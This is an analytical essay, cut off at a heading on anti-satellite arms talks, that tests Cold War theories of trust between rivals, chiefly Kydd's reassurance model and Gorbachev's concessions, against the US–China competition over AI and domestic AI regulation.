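# How far US–Soviet trust theories apply to the US–China rivalry over AI

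## What trust theories say about rivals

A state trusts a rival when its leaders believe, strongly enough to act on it, that the rival would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Scholars of international relations developed much of their theory of trust between enemies by studying one pair, the United States and the Soviet Union, during the Cold War, from the late 1940s to around 1990. They wanted to know how two governments that expected the worst of each other sometimes cooperated, and why they so often failed to when both stood to gain.

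People who write about the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence often compare it to the Cold War, but the comparison fits only loosely. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, led opposed ideological blocs and limited weapons that a satellite could count. The United States and China are large trading partners, companies build most of the AI technology, and the same model can serve a bank or an army. No instrument can count AI capability the way a satellite counts missile silos. Theories built on the Soviet rivalry can still be checked against the Chinese one, because they make narrower claims than a slogan such as "rivals must build trust", which could be applied to any rivalry. One of the theories includes an inequality whose terms can be debated one at a time.

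Most of this work starts from the security dilemma, in which one state arms because it is afraid, its neighbour cannot tell fear from ambition and arms too, and both end up less safe. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, point out that uncertainty alone causes this harm. If states knew each other's intentions, those with benign aims would cooperate, and only states with conflicting aims would compete.

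### Gestures, misreadings and summits

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed an early strategy for reducing tension between rivals, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side should begin making conciliatory moves on its own, each small and reversible enough to keep it secure, to press the other side to reciprocate. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, President Kennedy knew the book when he made his overture to Moscow in 1963.

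Deborah Welch Larson was more interested in why overtures fail. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, Larson (1997) defined a missed opportunity as a situation in which both sides would have preferred at least one possible agreement to none. She argued that policy-makers often miss such chances because they misjudge an opponent's motives and then dismiss its cooperative offers. Much like Osgood, she proposed either a series of limited agreements that test the other side's good faith at little risk, or unilateral concessions that are part of a consistent policy.

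Nicholas Wheeler argues that leaders who meet in person can come to trust each other once each understands how their own actions have frightened the other. He makes this argument in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) and summarises it in the University of Birmingham's *Trust in Face-to-Face Diplomacy*. Scholars who discussed the book in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-4* thought it important but found its conditions very demanding, and noted that only one of its three cases ended in both a personal bond and an agreement. Ku and Mitzen (2022) studied the 1985 Geneva summit between Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and argued that "system trust" complements personal trust. They find it in the way diplomacy lets a state appear as a person.

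Osgood's steps must be small enough to be safe and large enough to matter, but none of these theories specifies how small that is or how much trust is enough. Andrew Kydd's model provides an answer to both questions.

### Kydd's model of reassurance

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, treated trust as a state's estimate of the probability that its rival is trustworthy. A trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, and an untrustworthy state prefers to exploit. Each state knows its own type but can only estimate its rival's. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, as when two governments have promised to scrap missiles and neither can yet check whether the other has done so. The payoffs below are simplified, and the numbers are illustrative.

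| Outcome for the state | Trustworthy type | Untrustworthy type |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | 4 | 3 |
| It exploits the rival (T) | 3 | 4 |
| Both defect (P) | 2 | 2 |
| The rival exploits it (S) | 0 | 0 |

An untrustworthy state does better by defecting whatever its rival does, so in a single round it always defects. A trustworthy state has a real decision to make. Call p the probability, in its own estimate, that the rival is trustworthy, and suppose that a trustworthy rival would cooperate. Cooperating then brings pR + (1−p)S on average, and defecting brings pT + (1−p)P. Cooperating is at least as good when

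p ≥ (P−S) / ((R−T) + (P−S))

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. With R=4, T=3, P=2 and S=0, it is 2/3, or 0.67. A trustworthy state that puts the chance of its rival cooperating at 0.3 expects 1.2 from cooperating and 2.3 from defecting, so it defects. If its rival is also trustworthy and equally wary, both defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by cooperating.

The threshold depends on two differences. P−S is the extra damage a state suffers when it cooperates and its rival does not, and R−T is what a trustworthy state gains by cooperating with a partner who also cooperates. If being exploited did more damage, say S=−4, the threshold would rise to 0.86. Each state's trust in the other must also meet the threshold. A trustworthy state that is quite sure its rival is trustworthy should still defect if it expects the rival to defect first out of suspicion.

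So something has to move p. Kydd's answer is reassurance through costly signals: acts that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to perform. Let r be the chance that a trustworthy state sends a given signal and q the chance that an untrustworthy one does. After seeing the signal, an observer who reasons by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, should move from p to

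pr / (pr + (1−p)q)

Suppose the initial belief that a state is trustworthy is p=0.3, and trustworthy states always send the signal (r=1). If an untrustworthy state would send it only one time in five (q=0.2), belief rises to 0.68, just past the threshold, and cooperation starts. If an untrustworthy state would send it six times in ten (q=0.6), belief rises only to 0.42 and cooperation doesn't start. To raise belief from 0.3 to the threshold, a signal must be almost five times as likely to come from a trustworthy state as from an untrustworthy one. Weaker signals can also reach the threshold if repeated, but with q=0.6 it takes four, since three leave belief at 0.665. Even four may not be enough, because this calculation treats each signal as independent evidence, and a state willing to bluff once is probably willing to bluff again.

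Officials have to estimate r and q themselves. The policy-makers Larson describes set q too high because they assume that a hostile rival would have made the same offer, so they learn nothing from it. Wheeler thinks that leaders read each other's signals correctly only after they have begun to trust each other. If so, the formula would describe the late stages of reconciliation and be of little help at the start. Kydd's argument requires the observer to have at least a rough idea of what a hostile state would be unwilling to offer.

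### How large the first step should be

Whether a state would lose too much by making a move depends on the stakes, so Kydd's full game has two rounds. The first round is the same as the second, except that every payoff is multiplied by a weight, α, so α=0.5 means half the stakes. Both sides see the first-round moves before they choose again, and a state that defected in the first round can expect defection in return.

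If p is again 0.3, a trustworthy state that cooperates in the opening round expects 1.2α from that round, compared with 2.3α if it defects, so cooperating lowers its expected payoff by 1.1α. But cooperating also gives it a chance to show that it is trustworthy. There is a 0.3 chance that the rival is trustworthy too, in which case each state gets 4 in the main round instead of 2, an average gain of 0.6. Cooperating first therefore benefits a trustworthy state as long as α is below about 0.55. An untrustworthy state could also cooperate first as a bluff, hoping to exploit a fooled rival in the main round. This also raises its expected main-round payoff by 0.6, but it lowers its expected opening-round payoff by 1.7α, because the state gives up the chance to exploit a cooperative rival immediately. It therefore bluffs only when α is below about 0.35.

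Between 0.35 and 0.55, only trustworthy states open by cooperating, so q is zero and one exchange reveals a state's type. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, a pattern of play that no player gains by abandoning and in which the types act differently. Below the range, the risk is low enough that untrustworthy states would fake the gesture, and above it, even trustworthy states find cooperating too dangerous. According to Kydd's abstract, reassurance works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Both types lose the same amount when a rival exploits them, but an untrustworthy state that cooperates also loses by passing up the chance to exploit its rival.

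Kydd concluded from this in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, that security-seeking states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with" (quoted in Yoder and Haynes), provided that they start small enough. The arithmetic above supports him up to a point, since a range of suitable stakes exists at any p above zero. But the range is narrow when mistrust is deep. At p=0.1 it runs from about 0.105 to 0.118 of the main stakes, and no government sizes its gestures that precisely.

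High initial trust creates a different problem. If p is already above the threshold and the opening stakes are low, trustworthy and untrustworthy states both cooperate in the opening round, so cooperating doesn't show which type a state is. The untrustworthy state waits until the main round to defect. It has even more reason to wait if it expects to grow stronger, which is why power shifts are so hard for the theory to handle.

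Kydd's own historical example was Gorbachev, whose concessions in the late 1980s he thought a hostile Soviet leader would not have made. Kydd's game leaves out private business, but *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* extends it to include firms. Two leaders announce that they will cooperate, and firms under competitive pressure start making expensive changes because they expect cooperation. Under ideal conditions, a sincere leader then needs only to state his intention, because an insincere one is unwilling to mislead firms into wasting money. Market imperfections can keep part of the leaders' real preferences hidden. The mechanism would have had little effect between Washington and Moscow, whose firms had few dealings with each other, but it is an early hint that trade may change the theory in ways that favour trust.

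### The model in a laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people behave like the players in Kydd's game, using 321 subjects, almost all of them undergraduates, at an experimental economics laboratory at Purdue University. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each. They paired subjects at random for every game and used payoffs to give each subject a type. In the main round, a trustworthy player, which they call "benign", earned $1 for mutual cooperation and $0.67 for exploiting the partner. An untrustworthy, or "hostile", player earned the reverse. Mutual defection paid each player $0.33, and an exploited player got nothing. By the formula above, the trust threshold for a single round with these payoffs is one half.

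Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which Yoder and Haynes set at one in three, one in two or two in three. The opening round carried a weight between 0.2 and 2. After it, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a $0.50 prize and said how sure they were. Then they played the main round. Yoder and Haynes deliberately made the setup favor cooperation, reasoning that failure under the best conditions would cast serious doubt on the theory. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two trustworthy players who followed the model would always have cooperated in the main round.

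Kydd predicted the directions of the effects correctly. Trustworthy players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative openings when the opening stakes were lowest and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest, so cooperating at higher stakes was better evidence of trustworthiness. Players also raised their confidence more after a cooperative opening at higher stakes. Trustworthy pairs cooperated in the main round most often at intermediate stakes, as the separating equilibrium requires.

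The sizes were another matter. With all levels of initial trust taken together, cooperation between trustworthy pairs peaked at just over 40 per cent. With high initial trust it peaked at 54 per cent. With low initial trust, such pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at middling stakes, which is hard to square with Kydd's claim that initial mistrust need not matter. (Yoder and Haynes grant that his own model narrows the range of suitable stakes as trust falls, so the result counts against his conclusion more than against his logic.)

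Part of the shortfall came from pessimism. Among trustworthy players, 43.4 per cent defected in conditions where they should have opened by cooperating, given how the other subjects were actually playing, and they earned less as a result. In one high-trust condition, cooperating earned $0.91 on average and defecting $0.65. The defectors also learned less from their partners. When a partner opened by cooperating, their trust rose by 0.189, against 0.254 for players who had cooperated, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent. This is close to Larson's account, drawn from diplomatic history, of people who have compatible aims but discount the evidence for it. Because pessimists defect, other players have good reason to be more careful.

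Yoder and Haynes think that policy-makers may be more rational than their subjects, who were students playing for small sums, in which case real cooperation could come closer to Kydd's predictions. But the subjects had advantages that foreign ministers lack. They knew the exact odds that their partner was trustworthy, they saw the partner's move without distortion, and nobody at home accused them of weakness. Governments do have years of dealings and the ability to talk, whereas these pairs had one silent gesture. The percentages do not transfer to diplomacy, but the dependence on initial trust probably does, because it appears in the subjects' behaviour and also, as a narrowing window, in the theory.

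### Whether anyone can know a rival's intentions

Offensive realists would reject this reasoning. Yoder and Haynes count John Mearsheimer, Sebastian Rosato and Evan Montgomery among the critics of reassurance, who they say argue that states can almost never be confident about each other's intentions. Because no higher authority will rescue a state that guesses wrong, a prudent state must act as if its rival were hostile, however unlikely that may be. On this view, gestures cannot help, because the conditions that make them credible hardly ever occur. When states are frightened, even sincere ones find meaningful concessions too risky. When hostile states would find it hard to exploit others, they make concessions too, to hide their intentions until a better moment.

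The objection to gestures is that few are both large enough to reassure a rival and small enough for a trustworthy state to risk. Kydd replies that such gestures exist at every level of trust. The argument for worst-case thinking is weaker. A state that assumes hostility whatever the evidence keeps p, its estimate of the probability that its rival is trustworthy, at zero. A rational state cannot do that while its rival does things that hostile states seldom do. Cooperation does not require certainty either, since the trustworthy state in the example needs a p of only 0.67. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states but may describe real decision-makers tolerably well, since a good share of their subjects behaved as it predicted.

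That seems right for ordinary stakes, but less so for extreme ones. If S is −100, so that being exploited is a catastrophe, the threshold rises to 0.99. A rational state would then behave almost exactly as an offensive realist would advise, even if it judged its rival correctly. The two camps disagree most when betrayal would hurt but a state could recover from it. Much of the argument over a particular rivalry is therefore about S, or how bad it would be to trust wrongly, and only partly about the other side's character.

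### The nuclear comparison in AI research

Researchers on AI governance also draw on the Cold War, mostly on its nuclear side. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look there for lessons about the early control of a new technology, strategy between great powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. These scholars justify the comparison by the scale of possible harm and because both technologies have civilian and military uses. They also largely agree on its limits. AI is software and hard to detect, private firms lead its development, it changes faster than institutions do, and governments share no view of its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Most of the scholars decline to call the competition as a whole an arms race, since AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They disagree about checking compliance.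 Many doubt that inspectors could monitor software as they monitored warheads, while Mauricio Baker argues that the problem might become manageable if inspectors concentrated on the specialised chips that AI needs.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even without a close resemblance, because nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for strategic competition, examples of what to avoid, and proof that governments once took very bold proposals seriously. She reviewed works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so her sample leans toward people who already thought the exercise worthwhile. Still, her argument suits Kydd's model well, because the threshold formula is not specific to missiles and can represent a difference between the two rivalries as a change in R, T, P, S, r or q. The nuclear study in her review that bears most directly on trust is Jeffrey Ding's, on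 American help with nuclear safety for Russia and China. He found that sharing more complex safety technologies required more trust between the two sides, because explaining the technologies risked exposing secrets.

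## Gorbachev's concessions and why they were believed

When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, hardly anyone in Washington expected a Soviet government to keep its word. The invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 had ended a decade of détente, and in 1983 Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire. By the end of 1989, Reagan had taken the phrase back, and his more sceptical successor, George H. W. Bush, had begun to work with Gorbachev. Scholars of costly signals often treat these years as their best example. Moscow made four large concessions during them, and some were much better evidence of its intentions than others.

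### Missiles and Afghanistan

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had more of them, so it destroyed 1,846 while the United States destroyed 846. Moscow also let American inspectors visit its missile sites and keep watch outside a missile factory. Soviet governments had long resisted such inspections. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) describes how Eisenhower's defence secretary, Thomas Gates, dismissed Soviet disarmament gestures in 1960 because Moscow had not offered effective inspection.

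Kydd calls the treaty Moscow's first important costly signal. A hostile leadership would have wanted to keep missiles that could reach Paris and Bonn but not New York, because those missiles gave Western Europeans a reason to doubt that Washington would risk an attack on the United States to defend them. But the missile cuts alone were weaker evidence than they seem. Western critics complained that the treaty left the Soviet advantage in tanks and troops intact and removed weapons that NATO relied on to deter an invasion. A Soviet leader who hoped to use that advantage might have signed gladly. The inspections were stronger evidence, because a government that plans to cheat has little reason to admit inspectors who would catch it.

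American intelligence analysts changed their views little. In an estimate dated 1 December 1988, a year after the signing, they wrote that Gorbachev's reforms had so far not changed the basic elements of Soviet defence policy. Reagan's view had changed more. When a reporter on the Kremlin grounds asked him about the "evil empire" on 31 May 1988, he answered that he had been talking about "another time, another era" (National Security Archive, 2008).

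Soviet troops left Afghanistan between May 1988 and 15 February 1989. A hostile leadership would have disliked abandoning a client government on its own border, but hostile states also leave wars they are losing, so the withdrawal was weak evidence of whether the Soviet leadership was hostile. In December 1988 Michael Armacost, an under secretary of state, told Pakistan's ambassador that Moscow would probably meet its deadline, and he took the absence of invective from Gorbachev as a sign of this (National Security Archive, 2018). He thought that none of Gorbachev's proposals for an Afghan peace were new or serious, and he attributed one Soviet overture to desperation. Armacost had come to expect Moscow to keep its promise without changing his opinion of its motives.

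### Half a million troops

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, out of about five million, and he asked for nothing in return. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) lists his other promises. Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union would lose 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband, and the units trained for assault landings and river crossings would leave too. The choice of units was at least as informative as the total, because an army needs assault crossing troops to attack but can defend its own side of a river without them.

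Gorbachev also took a risk at home. When he told the full Politburo on 3 November that the cuts would be unilateral, he left out the numbers. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev was clearly nervous, with the defence minister in the room. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that, on the day of the speech, a Soviet spokesman said Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff and an opponent of such cuts, had retired for "reasons of health".

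Bowen thinks this risk made the gesture credible. He studied nine Soviet attempts at reassurance and argues that American officials believed a gesture when they saw that the Soviet leader had endangered his own position to make it, for instance by angering his generals. In Kydd's model the state bears the burden, whereas in Bowen's account the leader does. The same risk also gave Washington a new worry, because a leader who had alarmed his own army might not last, and his successor could send the divisions back. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, could therefore believe both that Gorbachev was sincere and that the Soviet Union was still dangerous. Kydd's game cannot represent this combination, because each state keeps the same type through both rounds.

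In January 1960, Nikita Khrushchev also announced a cut in Soviet forces, to about 2.4 million. Bowen finds that Eisenhower's officials largely accepted the figures and knew that Khrushchev was challenging his own military. But they trusted him no more than before. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, explained that Khrushchev was a "missile enthusiast" who thought that rockets could do the work of soldiers. A hostile leader with new missiles would have made the same cut. Gorbachev had no such substitute for soldiers in 1988, since he had just given up one class of missile and was pressing for a treaty to halve the long-range ones.

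Washington still took a year to be convinced. Bowen and the National Security Archive cite papers that record the argument almost month by month.

| Date | Document or occasion | What officials concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Late November 1988 | Special National Intelligence Estimate 11-16-88 | Moscow would rather trade cuts with NATO, and might present a reorganisation of its army as a unilateral reduction |
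| 7 December 1988 | Douglas MacEachin, head of Soviet analysis at the CIA, testifies to senators | Anyone who had forecast a cut of 500,000 a week earlier would have been called crazy |
| 22 January 1989 | Scowcroft's public remarks | Gorbachev wants to make trouble inside NATO by means of a peace offensive |
| April 1989 | National Intelligence Estimate 11-4-89 | Analysts disagree on whether the changes are tactical or fundamental |
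| 12 May 1989 | Bush's speech at Texas A&M University | Moscow must earn a new relationship, because it has made promises before and gone back on them |
| 22 September 1989 | National Security Directive 23 | The United States wants changes that Moscow could reverse only at great cost |
| October 1989 | National Intelligence Council memorandum | The withdrawal is real and will reduce Soviet combat power in Eastern Europe |

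Bush's September directive comes close to defining a costly signal, and the October memorandum partly answers whether the Soviets had sent one. By 1 September, its analysts had counted up to 2,800 tanks, 180 combat aircraft and three tank divisions withdrawn from Eastern Europe, around half of what Gorbachev had promised there. From the Atlantic to the Urals, however, the Soviet army had completed only 16 per cent of the promised tank cut. It was not destroying the tanks it brought home from Eastern Europe, although Soviet officers had said it would, and it was using artillery from the departing divisions to strengthen those that stayed. The analysts thought most of this made military sense. They still judged that Soviet offensive power in Eastern Europe would fall a great deal, and that Gorbachev would not endanger his larger aims for small advantages that the West would soon discover.

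### Eastern Europe in 1989

Gorbachev had also told the United Nations that freedom of choice was a universal principle with no exceptions. In 1989 Poles, Hungarians, East Germans, Czechoslovaks, Bulgarians and Romanians tested him on it, and by the end of the year communist parties had lost or were losing power in all six countries. Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but in 1989 the Soviet army did not intervene.

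A hostile leadership would have been less likely to make this concession than any of the other three. Moscow gave up the buffer that Stalin had built and the bases from which any attack on Western Europe would have started. The concession was also very hard to undo. A later Soviet leader could have sent a tank division back to Saxony by train, but could have restored a communist government there only by invading.

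Bowen dates the change in Bush's view to the Malta summit on 2 and 3 December 1989, where talking with Gorbachev persuaded Bush that Moscow was unlikely to use force against the democratic movements or German reunification. This gives some support to Wheeler, who believes in the power of such meetings. But Bush had also met Gorbachev in New York harbour on the day of the UN speech, and Bowen finds no evidence that this meeting affected how Bush interpreted the troop cuts. By the Malta summit, the Berlin Wall had been open for three weeks, so Bush had much more evidence to consider than Gorbachev's manner.

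### Weakness or intention

The main rival explanation is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the Cold War. On this view, the concessions showed that the state had run out of money, and any leader, friendly or hostile, would have made them. William Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks are prominent among the scholars who stress material pressure, and Robert English replied to them by defending the role of new ideas. Gorbachev himself gave evidence for the material explanation. On 3 November 1988 he told the Politburo that the country spent more than twice as much as the United States on its military needs, and that publishing the figures would ruin his foreign policy. A year later, National Intelligence Council analysts called his economic agenda an overriding consideration.

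In Kydd's terms, decline raises the chance that a hostile state would make the same gesture, so the gesture carries less information. In the *CIA National Intelligence Estimate* of April 1989, the analysts who considered Soviet policy tactical believed Moscow was seeking breathing space and feared it would become combative again once its economy recovered.

The economic explanation predicts a retreat, but not the one Gorbachev made. The economy already needed reform when Yuri Andropov led the country in the early 1980s, and he responded with a drive against corruption and a few efficiency measures. A government short of money also has a strong reason to demand something in return for its concessions. In their estimate of November 1988, American analysts expected Moscow to do just that, because trading cuts with NATO would preserve the balance between the two sides, but Gorbachev made the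 cuts without requiring NATO to match them. He did so partly to keep talks moving under a new American president, and one of his advisers, Georgy Arbatov, had suggested a unilateral step for this reason in June 1988. But a leader who mainly wanted breathing space could have had it and got more in return.

Eastern Europe is the hardest part to settle. Bowen concludes that by the time of Malta, Gorbachev needed Western aid so badly that he could not have blocked change there. But Gorbachev still had the military means to do so, since the National Intelligence Council expected 24 Soviet divisions to remain in Eastern Europe even after the withdrawals. Poverty also does not reliably stop governments from using force. In June 1989 the Chinese leadership, which ruled a much poorer country, sent its army against protesters in Beijing.

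Decline probably explains why Moscow had to retrench, and Gorbachev's aims explain why it did so peacefully and without compensation. But decline also reassured Washington regardless of Soviet intentions, because it reduced the harm that a hostile Soviet Union could do if the Americans misjudged it. With the payoffs used earlier, raising the payoff for being exploited from 0 to 1 lowers the trust threshold from 0.67 to 0.5. After 1989 Washington could therefore cooperate with the Soviet Union without trusting it more than before, and some of what people remember as growing trust may have been declining danger. The Cold War has no case of a strong, rising rival making concessions on this scale, so it cannot show whether such concessions would be believed.

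### Six favourable conditions

The case had a number of features that made Gorbachev's gestures easier to read or safer to act on.

1. The sender was a state, and it owned what it gave up. Gorbachev could order a tank division home without asking a company or its shareholders.
2. He offered objects that outsiders could count, which is why American analysts were able to write that half of the promised withdrawal from Eastern Europe had taken place.
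3. The two countries traded little, so nobody in Washington had to wonder whether Moscow was making a military concession to protect its exports.
4. Two governments could settle the matter between themselves. Italy's foreign minister raised the British and French nuclear forces in December 1988 as a possible problem for later talks, but the INF Treaty had gone ahead without them.
5. The sender was in decline.
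6. The Soviet Union had an official doctrine of class struggle, so everyone could see when its leader dropped it. In the UN speech Gorbachev put the common interests of mankind in its place, and the American senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan called the speech an astounding statement of surrender in an ideological struggle.

Soviet decline differs from the other factors because it made Gorbachev's motives harder to judge but also made misplaced trust less dangerous. Ideology needs closer examination because Gorbachev's actions at home seem to have changed some Americans' minds before he withdrew any tanks from Eastern Europe.

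### Domestic choices as evidence

In December 1986 Gorbachev released the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident, from internal exile. Over the next two years his government let far more Jews emigrate, allowed newspapers and film-makers to criticise the past, and legalised small private businesses. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later wrote that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. In late May 1988 Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, read the reform proposals for a coming party conference and told Reagan that the Soviet Union would never be the same. Within days, Reagan said he no longer considered the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

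A theory of trust based on arms cuts has trouble explaining why Soviet domestic reforms would reassure the West, because a newspaper article about Stalin does nothing to protect Western Europe. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policies are often more useful than arms reductions for building trust between rivals, because they can indicate a state's international intentions without leaving it open to exploitation. Freeing a dissident has much the same result whatever the rival does, a property McManus and her coauthors call independence, whereas a government that scraps missiles will suffer if its rival keeps its own.

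The earlier payoffs can show how much independence is needed. Suppose that a share β of what a trustworthy government gets from a reform depends only on its own choice, and the rest depends on its rival as well. On the independent share it gets 4 from reforming and 3 from refusing, because it likes the reform. On the remaining share, if it is certain that its rival will exploit it, it gets 0 from reforming and 2 from refusing. Reform is then the better choice when

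4β > 3β + 2(1−β)

which means when β is above 2/3. That is the same number as the trust threshold, and the algebra behind the two is identical. A choice that pays off regardless of the rival does the same work as confidence in the rival. Above this level a trustworthy government will reform even if it trusts its rival not at all.

Sufficiently independent reforms also avoid the problem of choosing the size of the first step, which is hard with arms cuts when mistrust is deep. A government that wants such a reform can safely make it at any size, while a hostile government would lose more by faking a larger one. That would explain why Gorbachev could begin with changes that were revolutionary by Soviet standards when neither side dared to begin with a large arms cut.

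The argument from domestic reform assumes that governments which favor the reform are also ones that would not exploit a partner, which is not always true. Gorbachev told Reagan and Bush in December 1988 that he wanted a stronger Soviet economy and had no intention of using it to threaten them. A hostile leader would also have wanted a stronger economy, so market reforms revealed little about his intentions. Freer speech and contested elections were better evidence, because they weakened the party's control over its own country. Some domestic measures were also tied to American policy. A 1974 US law had linked normal trade terms to emigration, so Moscow could hope to gain something by letting people leave.

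McManus's explanation also fits Reagan better than Bush. Bush and Scowcroft had watched the same reforms for three years, yet in February 1989 Bush still told Congress that the Soviet military served objectives that were too often in conflict with American ones. Domestic change seems to have made Reagan's officials more willing to trust Gorbachev, while their more sceptical successors wanted the Soviet Union to withdraw divisions and give up control of Eastern European governments.

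Domestic reforms can reassure a foreign government without being liberal, if they address what that government fears. After Park Chung-hee took power in a military coup in South Korea in 1961, American intelligence analysts could not rule out that he was a long-term communist agent, since he had a communist past. His government arrested communists and pushed through economic reforms by decree. Washington at first held back its support but received him at the White House before the end of the year. American officials wanted proof that he was on their side against communism, and a crackdown gave them better proof than an election would have.

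### Ideology between Washington and Beijing

In 2020, two officials in Donald Trump's first administration described China in the language of the early Cold War. The national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, cast Xi Jinping as Joseph Stalin's successor, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called Xi a true believer in a bankrupt totalitarian ideology. Michael McFaul, a political scientist and former ambassador to Moscow, quotes both and partly disagrees. His *Cold War Lessons and Fallacies for US-China Relations Today* (2020) argues that the Cold War analogy distorts more than it illuminates, mostly because China's economy is much stronger than the Soviet one was. He does see a real likeness in ideology, because China is a one-party Leninist state that has become more autocratic under Xi, the US and Chinese systems are a standing challenge to each other, and both governments spend money to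 spread their ideas abroad.

Others reject the comparison more broadly. Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence, said that there was no cold war with China, the former diplomat Chas Freeman wrote that the struggle was not a repeat of the old one, and the political scientist John Mueller thought that fears of a new one were unjustified. McFaul's own account partly supports them. Most Soviet allies were communist regimes, while China has a formal military alliance only with North Korea. China could never show a change of heart as Gorbachev did in 1989, because it has no Warsaw Pact to let go.

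Trust depends more on whether a change at home reveals anything about a rival's conduct abroad than on how sharply the two ideologies clash. The Soviet pattern mostly does not hold for China. Beijing brought in markets from the late 1970s and kept the party in power, so another round of economic reform would not look like a change of ideology. If it succeeded, it might even alarm people in Washington. McFaul, for example, advises American officials to stop pressing China to reform its state-owned companies because he thinks reform would make China stronger.

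Political reform would be stronger evidence of China's intentions, but a 2013 Central Committee communiqué described the promotion of Western constitutional democracy as an attempt to undermine the party's leadership. If Chinese leaders believe that, they would expect the United States to exploit a freer press or the release of dissidents. Such steps were safe for Gorbachev because they were independent of the rivalry, but Chinese leaders would not see them that way, and Gorbachev's fate will not have changed their minds. A Chinese government could therefore refuse these reforms even if it were peaceful towards the United States, so Washington would be wrong to treat the refusal as strong evidence of hostility.

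Under the theory of domestic signals, a domestic choice that revealed a shared fear could reassure a rival without making the two political systems more alike. American and Chinese leaders have built trust on a shared fear before. Richard Nixon went to Beijing in 1972, during the Cultural Revolution, when China was considerably more repressive than it is now. Both governments feared the Soviet Union, and that fear brought them together when liberalisation could not have.

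Beijing also has to interpret American conduct. Lauren Sukin and Helen Webley-Brown find that polarisation in the United States lowers confidence abroad in its commitments, whichever party is in power (Oxford Department of Politics and International Relations, *America's deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds*). Their study concerns commitments such as nuclear guarantees, so it does not measure what Beijing thinks. But Beijing faces the same problem that Bush had with Gorbachev, because even if a government is sincere, its successor may undo what it did.

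### Whether AI rules at home can reassure a rival

When a government regulates its own AI industry, its rival can watch, so such rules might seem able to play the same role. Two examples from 2023 show the difficulty. China's interim measures on generative AI required companies offering such services to the public to uphold socialist core values in their systems' output, but did not cover AI that an organisation built and used without offering it to the public. In October of that year, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

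The Chinese rule was largely independent of American policy, since the party benefits from controlling what chatbots say whatever Washington does. But it gave almost no evidence of how China would treat a rival, because a peaceful Chinese government and an aggressive one would both have written it. The American order was somewhat more relevant to Beijing's worries, but it lasted only fifteen months. It would have fallen far short of Bush's 1989 demand for changes that Moscow could reverse only with great difficulty.

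The problem extends beyond these two examples. A rule that limited how capable a country's models could become, or what its armed forces could do with them, would reveal a lot about its intentions, because a state that planned to exploit its rival would be very reluctant to adopt it. But how much the limit would hurt the country depends heavily on whether the rival adopts it too. Though domestic, the rule is in effect an arms control measure, and a government needs about as much trust to adopt it first as to scrap missiles first. Rules against fraud or fake images are safe to adopt alone, but a rival learns almost nothing about intentions from them.

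Rules against dangers that a government fears for its own sake fall in between. Suppose that a country requires its companies to stop their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, or to prove that they can shut a system down. This makes its own citizens safer even if its rival does nothing, so it can act first. A hostile government would want the same protection, so the rule is poor evidence of goodwill. It is decent evidence that the government takes the danger seriously, especially if the rule costs its companies sales and binds its own agencies too. In Kydd's terms, this bears on how much the government would gain from joint restraint on that one danger. It is little evidence of how the same government would behave over Taiwan or in a race for military AI.

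## The failed talks on satellite weapons and the problem of dual-use technology

Much of what Gorbachev gave up in the late 1980s was purely military, so American analysts could judge many of his promises by counting tanks. Counting was little help in limiting anti-satellite weapons, because a spacecraft that can meet a satellite in orbit to repair it can also destroy it. The two governments tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons, without producing a treaty. These talks are the closest Cold War parallel to a negotiation over AI because they concerned a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses.

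### Helsinki, Bern and Vienna

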